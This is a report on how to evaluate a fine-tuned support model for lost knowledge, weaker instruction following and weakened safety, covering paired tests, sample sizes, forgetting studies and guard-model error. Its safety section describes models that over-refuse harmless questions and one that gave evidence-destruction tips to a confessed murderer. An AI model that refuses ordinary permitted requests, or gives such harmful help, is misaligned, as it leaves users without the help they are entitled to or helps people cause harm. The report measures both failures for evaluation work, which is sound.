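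In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, Patodiya (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter model with a more heavily compressed 7-billion-parameter one on 542 programming tasks. The smaller model solved 48 tasks that the larger one didn't, and the larger model solved 45 that the smaller one didn't (p = 0.836). The smaller model's advantage was 0.55 points, with a 90% interval from −2.40 to +3.51. With a 3-point margin, this shows that the smaller model is non-inferior to the larger one, but not that the two are equivalent, since the smaller one could be 3.5 points better.

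Patodiya chose the 3-point margin after seeing the data, but discloses this and reports that the study's main verdicts hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) is more careful with margins calculated from the data, treating them only as bounds on how large an effect could be and not declaring equivalence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that McNemar's test can never detect a difference on a small enough benchmark.

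The 14-against-14 result also only barely passes. A score test, which recalculates the standard error on the assumption that the true rise is exactly 3 points, gives a p-value of about 0.051, which is a fail. Patodiya had the same problem with two of the four model sizes, where the score test gave 0.051 and another method gave 0.041. The team should name its method in the plan and use enough prompts that the choice rarely changes the result.

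### How many prompts are enough

Before running a test, the team should calculate the smallest change it could reliably detect. It will report a difference when the observed change exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If it wants an 80% chance of doing so (the test's power), the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of estimates fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below the truth. The smallest detectable change is therefore

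$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE \approx 2.8 \times SE$$

With a standard error of about 1.75, that is about 4.9 points. So the trial was lucky to detect a 4-point rise, if the true rise is 4 points. Writing $p_d$ for the share of discordant pairs, which is 28/300 here, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times p_d}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 2-point change takes about 1,830 prompts. Halving the change again would take four times as many.

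The team doesn't know $p_d$ in advance, and it strongly affects the p-value. A 4-point rise has a p-value of about 0.0005 if 12 answers became unsafe and none became safe, but about 0.18 if 40 became unsafe and 28 became safe. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's score. For a parent with a 10% flagged rate, the rule predicts about 9% discordant pairs, close to the 9.3% in the example. But Wang's data all come from tests of whether answers are correct, so for safety tests it is better to measure $p_d$ in a small trial.

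Benchmarks in the same suite can differ greatly in how small a difference they can detect. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), who built the medical suite MedHELM, calculated the smallest detectable difference for each of its 35 benchmarks. It ranged from 0.7 to 9.2 points on a 100-point scale. Finding no difference would therefore be reassuring on the most sensitive benchmark but nearly meaningless on the least sensitive one.

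The calculation is slightly different for a non-inferiority test. If the true change is zero, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2 \times p_d}{\text{margin}^2}$$

or about 640 prompts for a 3-point margin and 1,440 for a 2-point margin. With only 300 prompts, a model that had not become any less safe would pass the 3-point test about half the time.

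### Noise in the answers

At temperatures above zero, a model may refuse an attack on one run and comply on the next. Wang separates this noise in the answers from the noise that comes from using a limited sample of questions. The paired standard error above already includes both. Rerunning the parent on the same prompts measures only the noise in the answers, so the spread between reruns understates the total uncertainty.

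The team can reduce the noise in the answers by having each model answer every prompt several times and averaging the verdicts. In an example by Miller, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang reports that an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers that to 8, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

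When each prompt's verdicts are averaged, its change can be a fraction, such as 0.25, so McNemar's test no longer applies. The team can calculate the variance of the changes directly or use a permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each prompt's change many times to see how large an average change arises by chance.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a way to reduce noise with less computation. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions correctly with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always gets the same half right and the other half wrong. Its answers no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples, and averaging repeated answers to the same questions cannot reduce it.

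### Translations and other related prompts

All the formulas so far assume that the prompts are independent. Suppose instead that the 300 prompts are 100 attacks, each in English, Korean and Chinese. If fine-tuning weakens the model's refusal of one attack in English, it will probably weaken it in Korean too, so the team has less than 300 prompts' worth of evidence. The remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the changes within each group of related prompts before squaring them:

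$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}} \Big(\sum_{i \in \text{group}} (D_i - \bar{D})\Big)^2}$$

If the three versions of an attack nearly always changed together, the standard error would grow from 1.75 to about 3.0 points. The 95% interval would be roughly −1.9 to +9.9 points, which includes zero, so there would no longer be statistically significant evidence of a regression.

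Miller measured this effect on real scores. On MGSM, which consists of 250 maths problems in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so the problem isn't always serious.

The company can avoid part of the problem by testing English and Korean separately, which it needs to do anyway. It still has to treat different wordings of one request, or warranty questions about the same passage, as one group. McNemar's test also assumes that questions are independent, so for grouped prompts the team should use the clustered standard error or a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this, as well as for paired tests and power calculations.

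### Variation between training seeds

A confidence interval calculated over prompts leaves out the variation between training seeds. Adding more prompts doesn't capture this variation, because they all test the same training run. The omission doesn't matter when deciding whether to ship that particular model, but it does if the company wants to know how training on its dialogues generally affects a model.

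To include the seeds, the team trains $S$ models that differ only in the seed and tests them all on the same prompts. It averages each prompt's change over the models, calculates the standard error over prompts as before, and adds the variation between runs:

$$SE_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{prompts}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the change across training runs. If it is 2 points and the team has trained only one model, the total standard error is about 2.7 points, and the interval around the 4-point rise widens to −1.2 to +9.2.

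A few runs give only a crude estimate of $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$. An estimate of 2 points from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 1 to 13. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that comparing two ways of training their Greek models would take about 11 seeds of each to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 of each to detect an effect of 3.2 points. A comparison with a fixed parent needs roughly half as many runs, because only one side varies. That is still more than most teams will train, and three seeds can serve only as a warning that results are unstable.

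The effect of seeds on a given benchmark is hard to predict. Wang compared models trained with different seeds and found more significant differences than chance would produce on one question-answering test, but fewer on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Changing the seed doesn't always change the conclusion. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models with five seeds, and although the scores varied, harmfulness rose substantially in every case.

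### Many tests and false alarms

A suite with two languages and several abilities easily produces 20 comparisons. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Related tests tend to produce false alarms together, so the chance of at least one is somewhat lower than if the tests were independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair appeared to differ 19% of the time, compared with 26% for six independent tests.

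The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection with fewer missed effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the reported differences, on average.

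Corrections for multiple testing were mostly designed to stop researchers from reporting false discoveries, but in a safety check, missing a regression is usually worse than investigating a false alarm. A test with 300 prompts has an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 4.9 points at the 5% threshold, but only a 41% chance after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. The original result of 20 against 8 would also no longer be significant after this correction, so the team might ship a less safe model because it had run 19 other tests.

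A better approach is to retest on new prompts whenever an uncorrected p-value is below 5%. A false alarm then has to occur twice, which has at most a 0.25% chance of happening in any one comparison and about a 5% chance across all 20. The second test can be larger, since only a few comparisons will need one.

The non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the model must pass all of them. If a model's flagged rate in Korean has risen by 3 points or more, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the Korean test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing every test.

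### Averages can hide a large drop

Averaging the whole suite into a single score avoids 20 comparisons but can conceal a loss in one ability, as in Kaplan's drift study. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1 8B from which developers had removed half the weights in a regular pattern before retraining it. Its accuracy fell from 19.0% to 12.7% on hard maths problems and from 32.9% to 29.4% on MMLU-Pro. Yet the simple average of its six benchmark scores rose from 29.1% to 29.5%, because the model gained 8.1 points on a reasoning test and 5.4 on instruction following. In a ten-task retrieval test, a 10-point loss on one task lowers the average by only 1 point.

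Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to test a whole suite:

- The pooled test adds up the discordant pairs from all benchmarks and runs one McNemar test. It works best when everything gets slightly worse.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a drop and calculates how often chance would produce one as strong somewhere in the suite. It works best when a single ability suffers.
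- Fisher's method combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks and falls between the other two.

When they stored the 8-billion-parameter instruct model's weights in 8 bits, the pooled test showed no significant difference (p = 0.21). The max-drop test gave p = 0.014, mainly because the model lost 17 correct answers and gained only 4 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They tested many compressed models, so this could be a false alarm, but a team should follow up a result like this. The max-drop test is the more useful of the two for narrow fine-tuning, which may damage one language without affecting the others.

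### Leaderboard gaps that disappear

The same methods show why a team should be cautious with published rankings, for instance when choosing a parent model. Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine well-known models. Although MMLU has 14,042 questions, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 possible pairs. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test; with a paired test, some of those gaps might have been significant.

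Mandujano Reyes compared six models of 6 to 7 billion parameters using their individual answers to a sample of 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Of the 15 pairs of models, 5 differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, examined how the choice of subjects adds uncertainty to the ranking of 15 models on MMLU. The ranking was clear when they treated every answer as independent, but when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, many positions overlapped and three models could each have been fourth. This wider uncertainty is the relevant one for a company whose own subject, late parcels, isn't in MMLU.

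Some model rankings hold up under significance testing. On *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of about 160 accounting tasks, 34 of 36 gaps between models remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The other two gaps were between models adjacent in the ranking and less than 2 points apart. Large gaps are generally reliable, but a 1-point lead is a poor reason to prefer one parent model over another.

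### Checking the company's plan

The company's plan requires every part to stay within its margin, which could apply to the observed change alone or to its whole 90% interval. If it applies only to the observed change, a model whose flagged rate has truly risen by 3 points will pass about half the time. Requiring the whole interval to be within the margin lowers that to about 5%, but the team then needs enough questions for a good model to pass.

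The table gives the chance that a model with no true change passes the stricter test. The discordant shares for MMLU-Pro and IFEval are close to those Kübler and colleagues found after 4-bit compression. The share for harmful requests comes from the 300-prompt trial, and the others are guesses.

| Part | Questions | Margin | Discordant share | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, English | 3,000 | 2 points | 20% | 79% |
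| Following instructions | 541 | 4 points | 15% | 78% |
| Harmful requests, each language | 700 | 3 points | 9.3% | 83% |
| Harmless requests | 500 | 4 points | 10% | 88% |
| Warranty answers, each language | 400 | 4 points | 10% | 81% |
| General knowledge, Korean | 1,000 | 3 points | 15% | 79% |

If the eight tests are independent, a model with nothing wrong with it passes all of them only about 19% of the time, even though each part looks adequate by itself. The plan therefore has too few questions for the stricter rule. Doubling the number of questions in every part would raise the chance of passing all eight tests to about 80%, as would widening every margin by about 40%.

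The company should probably keep the 3-point margin for harmful requests and use 1,400 of them, which adds about 23 hours of checking Korean translations, at a cost of roughly $1,200. IFEval has no more prompts to add, so the company would have to average several answers per prompt or accept a margin of nearly 6 points on that test.

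## Checking general knowledge and instruction following

The company plans to test general ability in English with two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, such as using no capital letters or highlighting at least two passages. A short program can check each instruction, and under strict scoring a model gets credit for a prompt only if it follows every instruction in it. The company needs both benchmarks because narrow fine-tuning can badly damage a model's ability to follow instructions while leaving its knowledge nearly intact.

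### A small model trained on compass questions

*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* gives a clear example of lost general ability in a small model. The researchers fully fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3 on questions that a program had generated from six sentence templates. One template produces questions such as where the lake is if you walk south along its east shore (it is to the west). Varying the directions, pronouns and verbs of movement turned the six templates into 5,760 questions, each with one of eight compass directions as its answer.

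The parent model answered 4.38% of the questions correctly, which is worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing, because it mostly repeated a direction from the question. A model trained on about 78% of the questions scored 100%, and so did a later model trained on new wordings.

The researchers also ran three ordinary benchmarks on the parent and on 11 models trained on different subsets of the questions. In PIQA, a model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday task makes sense. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are school science tests, nearly always with four options. All 11 models scored below the parent on all three benchmarks.

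| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Parent | Fine-tuned models | Drop in points | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 71.98% | 65.34–70.29% | 1.7–6.6 | 8–30% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 68.90% | 50.13–61.24% | 7.7–18.8 | 17–43% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 35.24% | 26.96–30.80% | 4.4–8.3 | 43–81% |

On ARC-Challenge, the parent scored only 10.24 points above chance and the worst fine-tuned model scored 1.96 points above it, so fine-tuning removed about 81% of the parent's advantage over guessing. Even the best fine-tuned model lost 43% of it. The researchers call the losses from fine-tuning minor and argue that the model's core abilities are intact because its scores remain far above chance, which is hard to accept for ARC-Challenge.

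These percentages are rough, because ARC-Challenge has only 1,172 questions and each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The ARC-Easy result is more reliable, because its smallest drop, 7.7 points, is more than five standard errors even without pairing the models' answers by question. The smallest PIQA drop could be noise.

The evaluation software calculated the probability each model gave each option and took the most probable one as the answer, so the models didn't write anything. A habit of replying "north" to everything therefore can't explain the losses in any simple way. But this scoring can't show whether the models now reply "north" to science questions, which a user would notice at once.

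The model that lost least on PIQA and ARC-Challenge had trained on one template, with 960 questions. The one that lost most on ARC-Challenge had trained on five templates, with 4,800 questions and five times as many weight updates. More training may well have caused more forgetting, but the researchers trained each model with only one seed, so some of the difference could be luck. They also didn't run these benchmarks on their final model. The previous version had trained on 107,520 examples, so the final model may have lost more.

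The study didn't test safety, answers based on retrieved documents, or other languages. The researchers consider the losses acceptable, which is reasonable for a robot that only has to work out directions, but a support assistant has to do much more.

### Counting the questions lost and gained

Alongside forgetting, $F$, Harmon and colleagues measure backward transfer, $BT$, which is the share of questions a model got wrong before training and right after it:

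$$F = \frac{n_{\text{right to wrong}}}{N}, \qquad BT = \frac{n_{\text{wrong to right}}}{N}$$

Questions that the model gets right both times count equally towards both scores, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The net drop in accuracy is therefore

$$a_{\text{pre}} - a_{\text{post}} = F - BT$$

Suppose the support model loses 330 of the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions and gains 270. Forgetting is 11%, backward transfer is 9%, and accuracy falls by 2 points. (McNemar's test compares the same two counts.)

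Some of those 330 may have been lucky guesses. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there is then one lucky one, so lucky guesses make up $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all questions. They multiply the lucky guesses before training by the error rate after it, and subtract the result from the measured forgetting:

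$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

The correction for backward transfer is the same size, so the difference between the two corrected figures is still the net drop, unless one of them has been cut off at zero.

The paper's worked example contains an error that could mislead anyone using it to check their code. In the example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, raw forgetting is 10%, and the paper gives the corrected figure as about 6%. By its formula, chance accounts for $(0.20/3) \times 0.30 = 2\%$, so the corrected figure should be 8%. The error appears in both the first version, from 2025, and the version published at ICLR 2026.

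The correction also assumes that guesses before and after training are independent, and it applies the model's overall error rate to questions the model had guessed. But a model that guessed on a question before training will often still not know the answer afterwards, so its error rate on those questions is higher. For example, a model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest afresh each time scores 70%, including 10% from lucky guesses. If training changes nothing, three-quarters of those lucky answers, or 7.5% of all questions, will be wrong the next time. The formula subtracts only 3%, so the model appears to have forgotten the answers to 4.5% of the questions.

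Real models often repeat the same guess, which makes such changes rarer. The company's plan already includes two runs of the parent model, so it can estimate the noise without settling which effect is larger. If 4% of answers go from right to wrong between those runs, that 4% is a better estimate than a formula would give.

### How forgetting varies with model size and data

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models, before and after various kinds of further training, on close to 100 groups of questions. They call forgetting low if fewer than 10% of questions go from right to wrong after the training, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that, so even low forgetting can mean losing nearly one question in ten.

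The table shows seven models that had more training after they had learned to follow instructions, as in the company's case. The figures are corrected for chance and come from the first version of Harmon and colleagues' paper.

| Model | Parameters | Further training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 7 billion | Small reasoning dataset | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| s1.1 | 14 billion | Same | 5.3% | 7.2% |
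| s1.1 | 32 billion | Same | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | Large dataset, several fields | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning | 7 billion | Large dataset, programming | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning | 14 billion | Same kind | 14.9% | 5.8% |
| OpenMath2 | 8 billion | Large dataset, mathematics | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Larger models forgot less. When trained on the same small dataset, models with 32 billion parameters forgot about half as much as those with 7 billion. The trend suggests that a 3-billion-parameter model would forget more than 7.7%, but the study has no model that small in this group.

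Results for the large datasets varied widely. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained why, though training on several fields seemed to help. The company's dataset is hard to place among these results because its 2,000 dialogues are close in number to the roughly 1,000 examples behind s1.1 but at least as narrow as the programming data.

The high figures for programming models may also overstate how much knowledge they lost. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that some models gave a number instead of the option letter requested, and others put the answer inside Python code. A scoring script can easily miss such answers. The 2026 version of the study added a language model to extract them.

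The quality of the data may also matter. In *Industrial-Instruction*, Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) used models to write multiple-choice questions about 906 Panasonic technical documents. They made one dataset with the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and another with the commercial model Claude Opus 4.6, each with about 13,600 questions. They then fully fine-tuned models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and ran MMLU before and after.

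Models trained on Claude's questions kept essentially all their general knowledge, while those trained on Qwen's lost a small but measurable amount. The Claude dataset had fewer faulty questions before filtering but cost roughly 100 times as much to generate. The same procedure produced both datasets, so the choice of generator plausibly caused the difference, although a small gap on MMLU could also come from the training seed. The result is encouraging for narrow synthetic data in general, but both the training data and MMLU consist of multiple-choice questions, so the test couldn't show whether the models got worse at other kinds of answers.

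### When the model stops following instructions

Tang and colleagues found a much larger average loss, 33.2 points, when they compared 19 fine-tuned models with the original models. Eight of the fine-tuned models were trained for mathematics, eight for programming and three for estimating the nutrients in a meal. The mathematics and programming models were popular downloads from Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the nutrition models themselves.

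| Models | Test | What earns the point | Parent | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | IFEval | Following every instruction | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics | MathIF | Obeying format rules in a maths answer | 50.1 | 21.3 |
| Mathematics | MGSM | Writing the word "answer" in the right language | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Programming | IFEval | Following every instruction | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBenchIF | Using exactly three comment lines | 31.5 | 19.1 |
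| Programming | SQuAD2.0 | Correct answer about an English passage | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Programming | FQuAD2.0 | Correct answer about a French passage | 81.0 | 66.2 |
| Programming | CoQA | Correct answer in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Programming | ACPBench | Correct answer about actions and plans | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | Meals described in other languages | Replying in the same language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
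| Nutrition | Requests unrelated to food | Recognising that there is no food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

Seven of the eleven rows measure whether the answer has the right form or language, or whether the model detects that a request doesn't fit its task. These scores fell by 40.2 points on average. In the MGSM row, for example, Tang and colleagues checked only the word that introduces the answer, so that row doesn't show that the models got worse at mathematics in other languages.

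Scores in the other four rows, which measure whether answers are correct, fell by 20.8 points on average. Another language model graded the three reading tests, so odd formatting should have mattered less there. The programming models evidently got worse at answering correctly as well as at following a format.

The average also depends heavily on the three nutrition models. Without their two rows, it would be 23.7 points instead of 33.2. Eight of the 19 models, including five of the eight programming models, have 14 or 32 billion parameters, so they aren't small. A 14-billion-parameter model had one of the largest individual losses, 73.4 points on CoQA, so size alone gives little protection.

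The nutrition models are the most useful comparison for the company. They have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Tang and colleagues trained them ten times over on 40,000 English meal descriptions. The prompt told the model to reply in the language of the description and to point out when a message had nothing to do with food. But every training example was in English and about food, so the model never had to act on either instruction. The test placed the unrelated requests inside the same nutrition prompt, so it doesn't show how the models would answer them in an ordinary chat.

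The same thing could easily happen to the support model if its prompt tells it to say when a question isn't about an order, but all 2,000 dialogues are about orders.

The training method seems to matter too. Tang and colleagues compared 11 models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours those that score well. The average IFEval score barely changed, from 42.8 to 42.6. However, the models were already specialised for reasoning and had low IFEval scores before this training, so their scores had less room to fall.

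Tang and colleagues propose a remedy called SFT-as-context, in which the fine-tuned model answers first and the parent model then sees that answer alongside the request and writes the final reply. For the mathematics models, this brought the IFEval score back to 69.8 and kept most of the gain on a maths competition. The combined method got 53.8% correct, compared with 56.0% for the fine-tuned models and 11.3% for their parents. For the nutrition models, recognition of unrelated requests returned to 98.0%.

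The method needs no retraining, but every request must go through two models. It also offers little protection if the first answer is harmful. When Tang and colleagues used models deliberately stripped of their refusals, the parent's final replies were harmful for 62% of requests, compared with 17% when it answered alone.

### Why one study found mild losses and the other severe ones

A difference in models can't be the whole explanation, because four of Tang and colleagues' eight mathematics models also appear in Harmon and colleagues' tables: s1.1-32B, LIMO, OpenThinker2-32B and OpenThinker3-7B. Harmon and colleagues found that these four forgot between 2.6% and 8.4% of questions, but each gained more questions than it lost, so their average scores on knowledge and reasoning rose. Yet the group of eight lost 18.6 points on IFEval.

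Harmon and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions, with a prompt that specified exactly how to give the answer. Tang and colleagues tested whether the mathematics models followed instructions about the form or language of their answers. A model can choose the correct option and still fail to write in lowercase when asked. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with CapTrack, a set of tests they developed for forgetting. In models of up to 80 billion parameters, forgetting went well beyond factual knowledge, with marked changes in robustness and in how the models behave by default.

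The two studies' results are closer for programming models, which got much worse in both. Those models had trained on large amounts of data from a single field, and Harmon and colleagues also suspected that weaker instruction following was the main cause. The compass study also found that a very small model can do worse on science questions even when it doesn't have to write an answer. On this evidence, the support model is more likely to lose instruction following than knowledge, but it is small enough that losing both is quite possible.

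### Running the tests on the support model

For MMLU-Pro, the company should have both models write out their answers, since customers will read those. It should then score the same questions by the probability each model gives to each option. If only the written score falls, the model has probably changed how it answers. If both scores fall, it is more likely to have lost knowledge, but proving that takes further tests. The company should also report forgetting and backward transfer by subject, next to the figures from the two parent runs.

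Both models should be tested on IFEval with a neutral system prompt, as an exception to the rule of using the product's own. If the product's prompt restricts the assistant to discussing orders, declining to write a poem in lowercase is correct, but IFEval counts it as a failure. With 541 prompts and about 15% of verdicts differing between the two models, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 4.7 points. It would almost certainly detect one as large as the mathematics models' 18.6 points.

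The plan also lacks a test like the one the nutrition models failed. The company can write 50 messages unrelated to orders, such as "Hello, world!" and a request for a cake recipe, and send them to both models with the product's real prompt. Fifty messages are too few to detect a small change, but they would easily reveal a model that answers a recipe request as if it were a complaint about a late parcel.

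## Checking refusals and harmful answers

A support model that treats a request for a cake recipe as a complaint may treat a request for help making a weapon the same way and ask for an order number. That reply is neither harmful nor a refusal, so it could pass one safety benchmark and fail another. The company therefore needs more than one score to decide whether fine-tuning made its model less safe.

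### Three rates to measure together

For harmful requests, the flagged rate is the share of the model's answers that a guard model labels unsafe, and the refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests it declines. Models rarely refuse ordinary questions, so tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to blow up an air mattress.

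A model can improve on one of these rates by doing worse on another. These invented figures show how, assuming the guard makes no mistakes.

| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmful requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 10% | 85% | 8% |
| Refuses far more often | 2% | 97% | 45% |
| Answers everything with one letter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gives safe advice where the parent refused | 10% | 60% | 4% |
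| Gives harmful help where the parent refused | 35% | 60% | 4% |

The model that refuses far more often than the parent also refuses nearly half of the harmless questions, even though it looks safer. The one-letter model is useless, but only its refusal rate shows this, because its flagged rate and over-refusal scores are perfect. The last two models have identical refusal rates, although only one has become more dangerous.

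The company's plan already sets margins for the flagged rate and over-refusal. The refusal rate doesn't need a margin, because an answer that explains a danger can be better than a bare refusal. But if the refusal rate changes a lot while the flagged rate stays the same, someone should read the answers to find out why.

### What the benchmarks contain

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the most useful benchmarks. One of them, SORRY-Bench, has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories of risk. It comes with a 7-billion-parameter evaluator model trained on 2,640 answers labelled by people. The evaluator outputs 1 if an answer directly helps with the request and 0 if the model declines or offers only loosely related material. The score is the share of 1s. It measures compliance, so a lower score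 is better.

XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. A refusal is a mistake on the first group and correct on the second, so a team should report the two groups separately. A model that answered everything would be right on 56% of the combined set. With only 250 safe prompts, the smallest detectable change is about 5.6 points if 10% of verdicts differ between the parent and the fine-tuned model.

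SafeTune, software by Seth and colleagues, scores each of its seven safety benchmarks with that benchmark's usual judge, then averages the seven refusal rates with equal weight. Harmful requests from OR-Bench, one of the seven, count towards this average, while its harmless but alarming prompts give a separate over-refusal figure. Seth and colleagues warn that the average is not a complete measure of safety and report tests of general ability alongside it. A team using SafeTune should also look at each of the seven scores.

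The company needs 1,400 harmful requests to apply its stricter rule and plans to use 700 from SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. It could add the 700 in BeaverTails-Eval, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used. These cover 14 categories and would bring the total to about 1,400 after the company removes duplicates.

### Four small models over five epochs

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned chat versions of Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters and of Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each model on five harmless English datasets with four LoRA settings, for 80 training runs in total. The settings combined a rank of 16 or 64 with training either two of the attention matrices in each layer or all the linear layers. After each of the five epochs (passes through the data), they tested the model on 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections, with Llama Guard 3 as the guard.

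One dataset was Alpaca, the general instruction collection. The other four have answers that a program can check, so the researchers could choose the most accurate version of each model, as a real team would. These are the flagged rates of those versions:

| Training data | Form of the answers | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
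| GSM8K, school maths | Worked solution | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k | Reasoning, then a letter | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| BoolQ, reading | True or false | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| ARC, school science | One letter | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |

Except when trained on ARC, both 8-billion-parameter models kept flagged rates within 3 points of their parents' rates. The 1-billion-parameter Llama got worse after training on every dataset, most clearly on BoolQ. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen had a very high flagged rate before fine-tuning, and training on any dataset but ARC reduced it by 13 to 22 points. So fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always make a model less safe, and results for one parent model are a poor guide to results for another.

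Flagged rates generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the task kept improving. The researchers don't know why safety recovered. Fraser and colleagues found instead that compliance with harmful requests rose or stayed high over five epochs, even though three researchers worked on both studies. Different measures may explain part of the conflict. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on Alpaca, the flagged rate fell between the first epoch and the fifth, but the compliance rate rose overall. Given these conflicting results, extra epochs aren't a reliable way for a company to restore safety.

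### When the answer to every question is one letter

The two highest figures in the table are probably wrong. Every training answer in the ARC data is a single letter, and models trained on it often answered the safety prompts with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of those answers unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone cause harm. These labels therefore reflect a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think Llama Guard mislabelled the answers because such exchanges are unlike its training data.

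In one of their examples, the user confesses to a murder and asks for a guide to destroying the evidence. The parent model, Llama 8B, first refuses but then gives cleaning tips, and the guard labels its answer unsafe. After training on BoolQ, the model answers "FALSE", and the guard labels that unsafe too. Comparing the guard's labels prompt by prompt would show no change, although the model has gone from giving dangerous help to saying nothing useful.

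A little arithmetic shows how large the error can be. Let $h$ be the share of answers that are really harmful, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the guard catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{flagged rate} = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

Suppose 5% of the parent's answers are harmful, and the guard catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The flagged rate is 6.4%. Now suppose the fine-tuned model answers only in single letters, none of them harmful, and the guard wrongly flags 40% of them. The flagged rate rises to 40%, while the true harmful rate falls from 5% to zero. Adding prompts would make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion, because a confidence interval accounts for chance variation but not for the guard's systematic error.

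A scoring rule that counts every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful would fail the one-letter model on every prompt, while a perfect guard would always pass it. The team couldn't tell from either result that the model could no longer hold a conversation.

### The benchmark and the evaluator can change the conclusion

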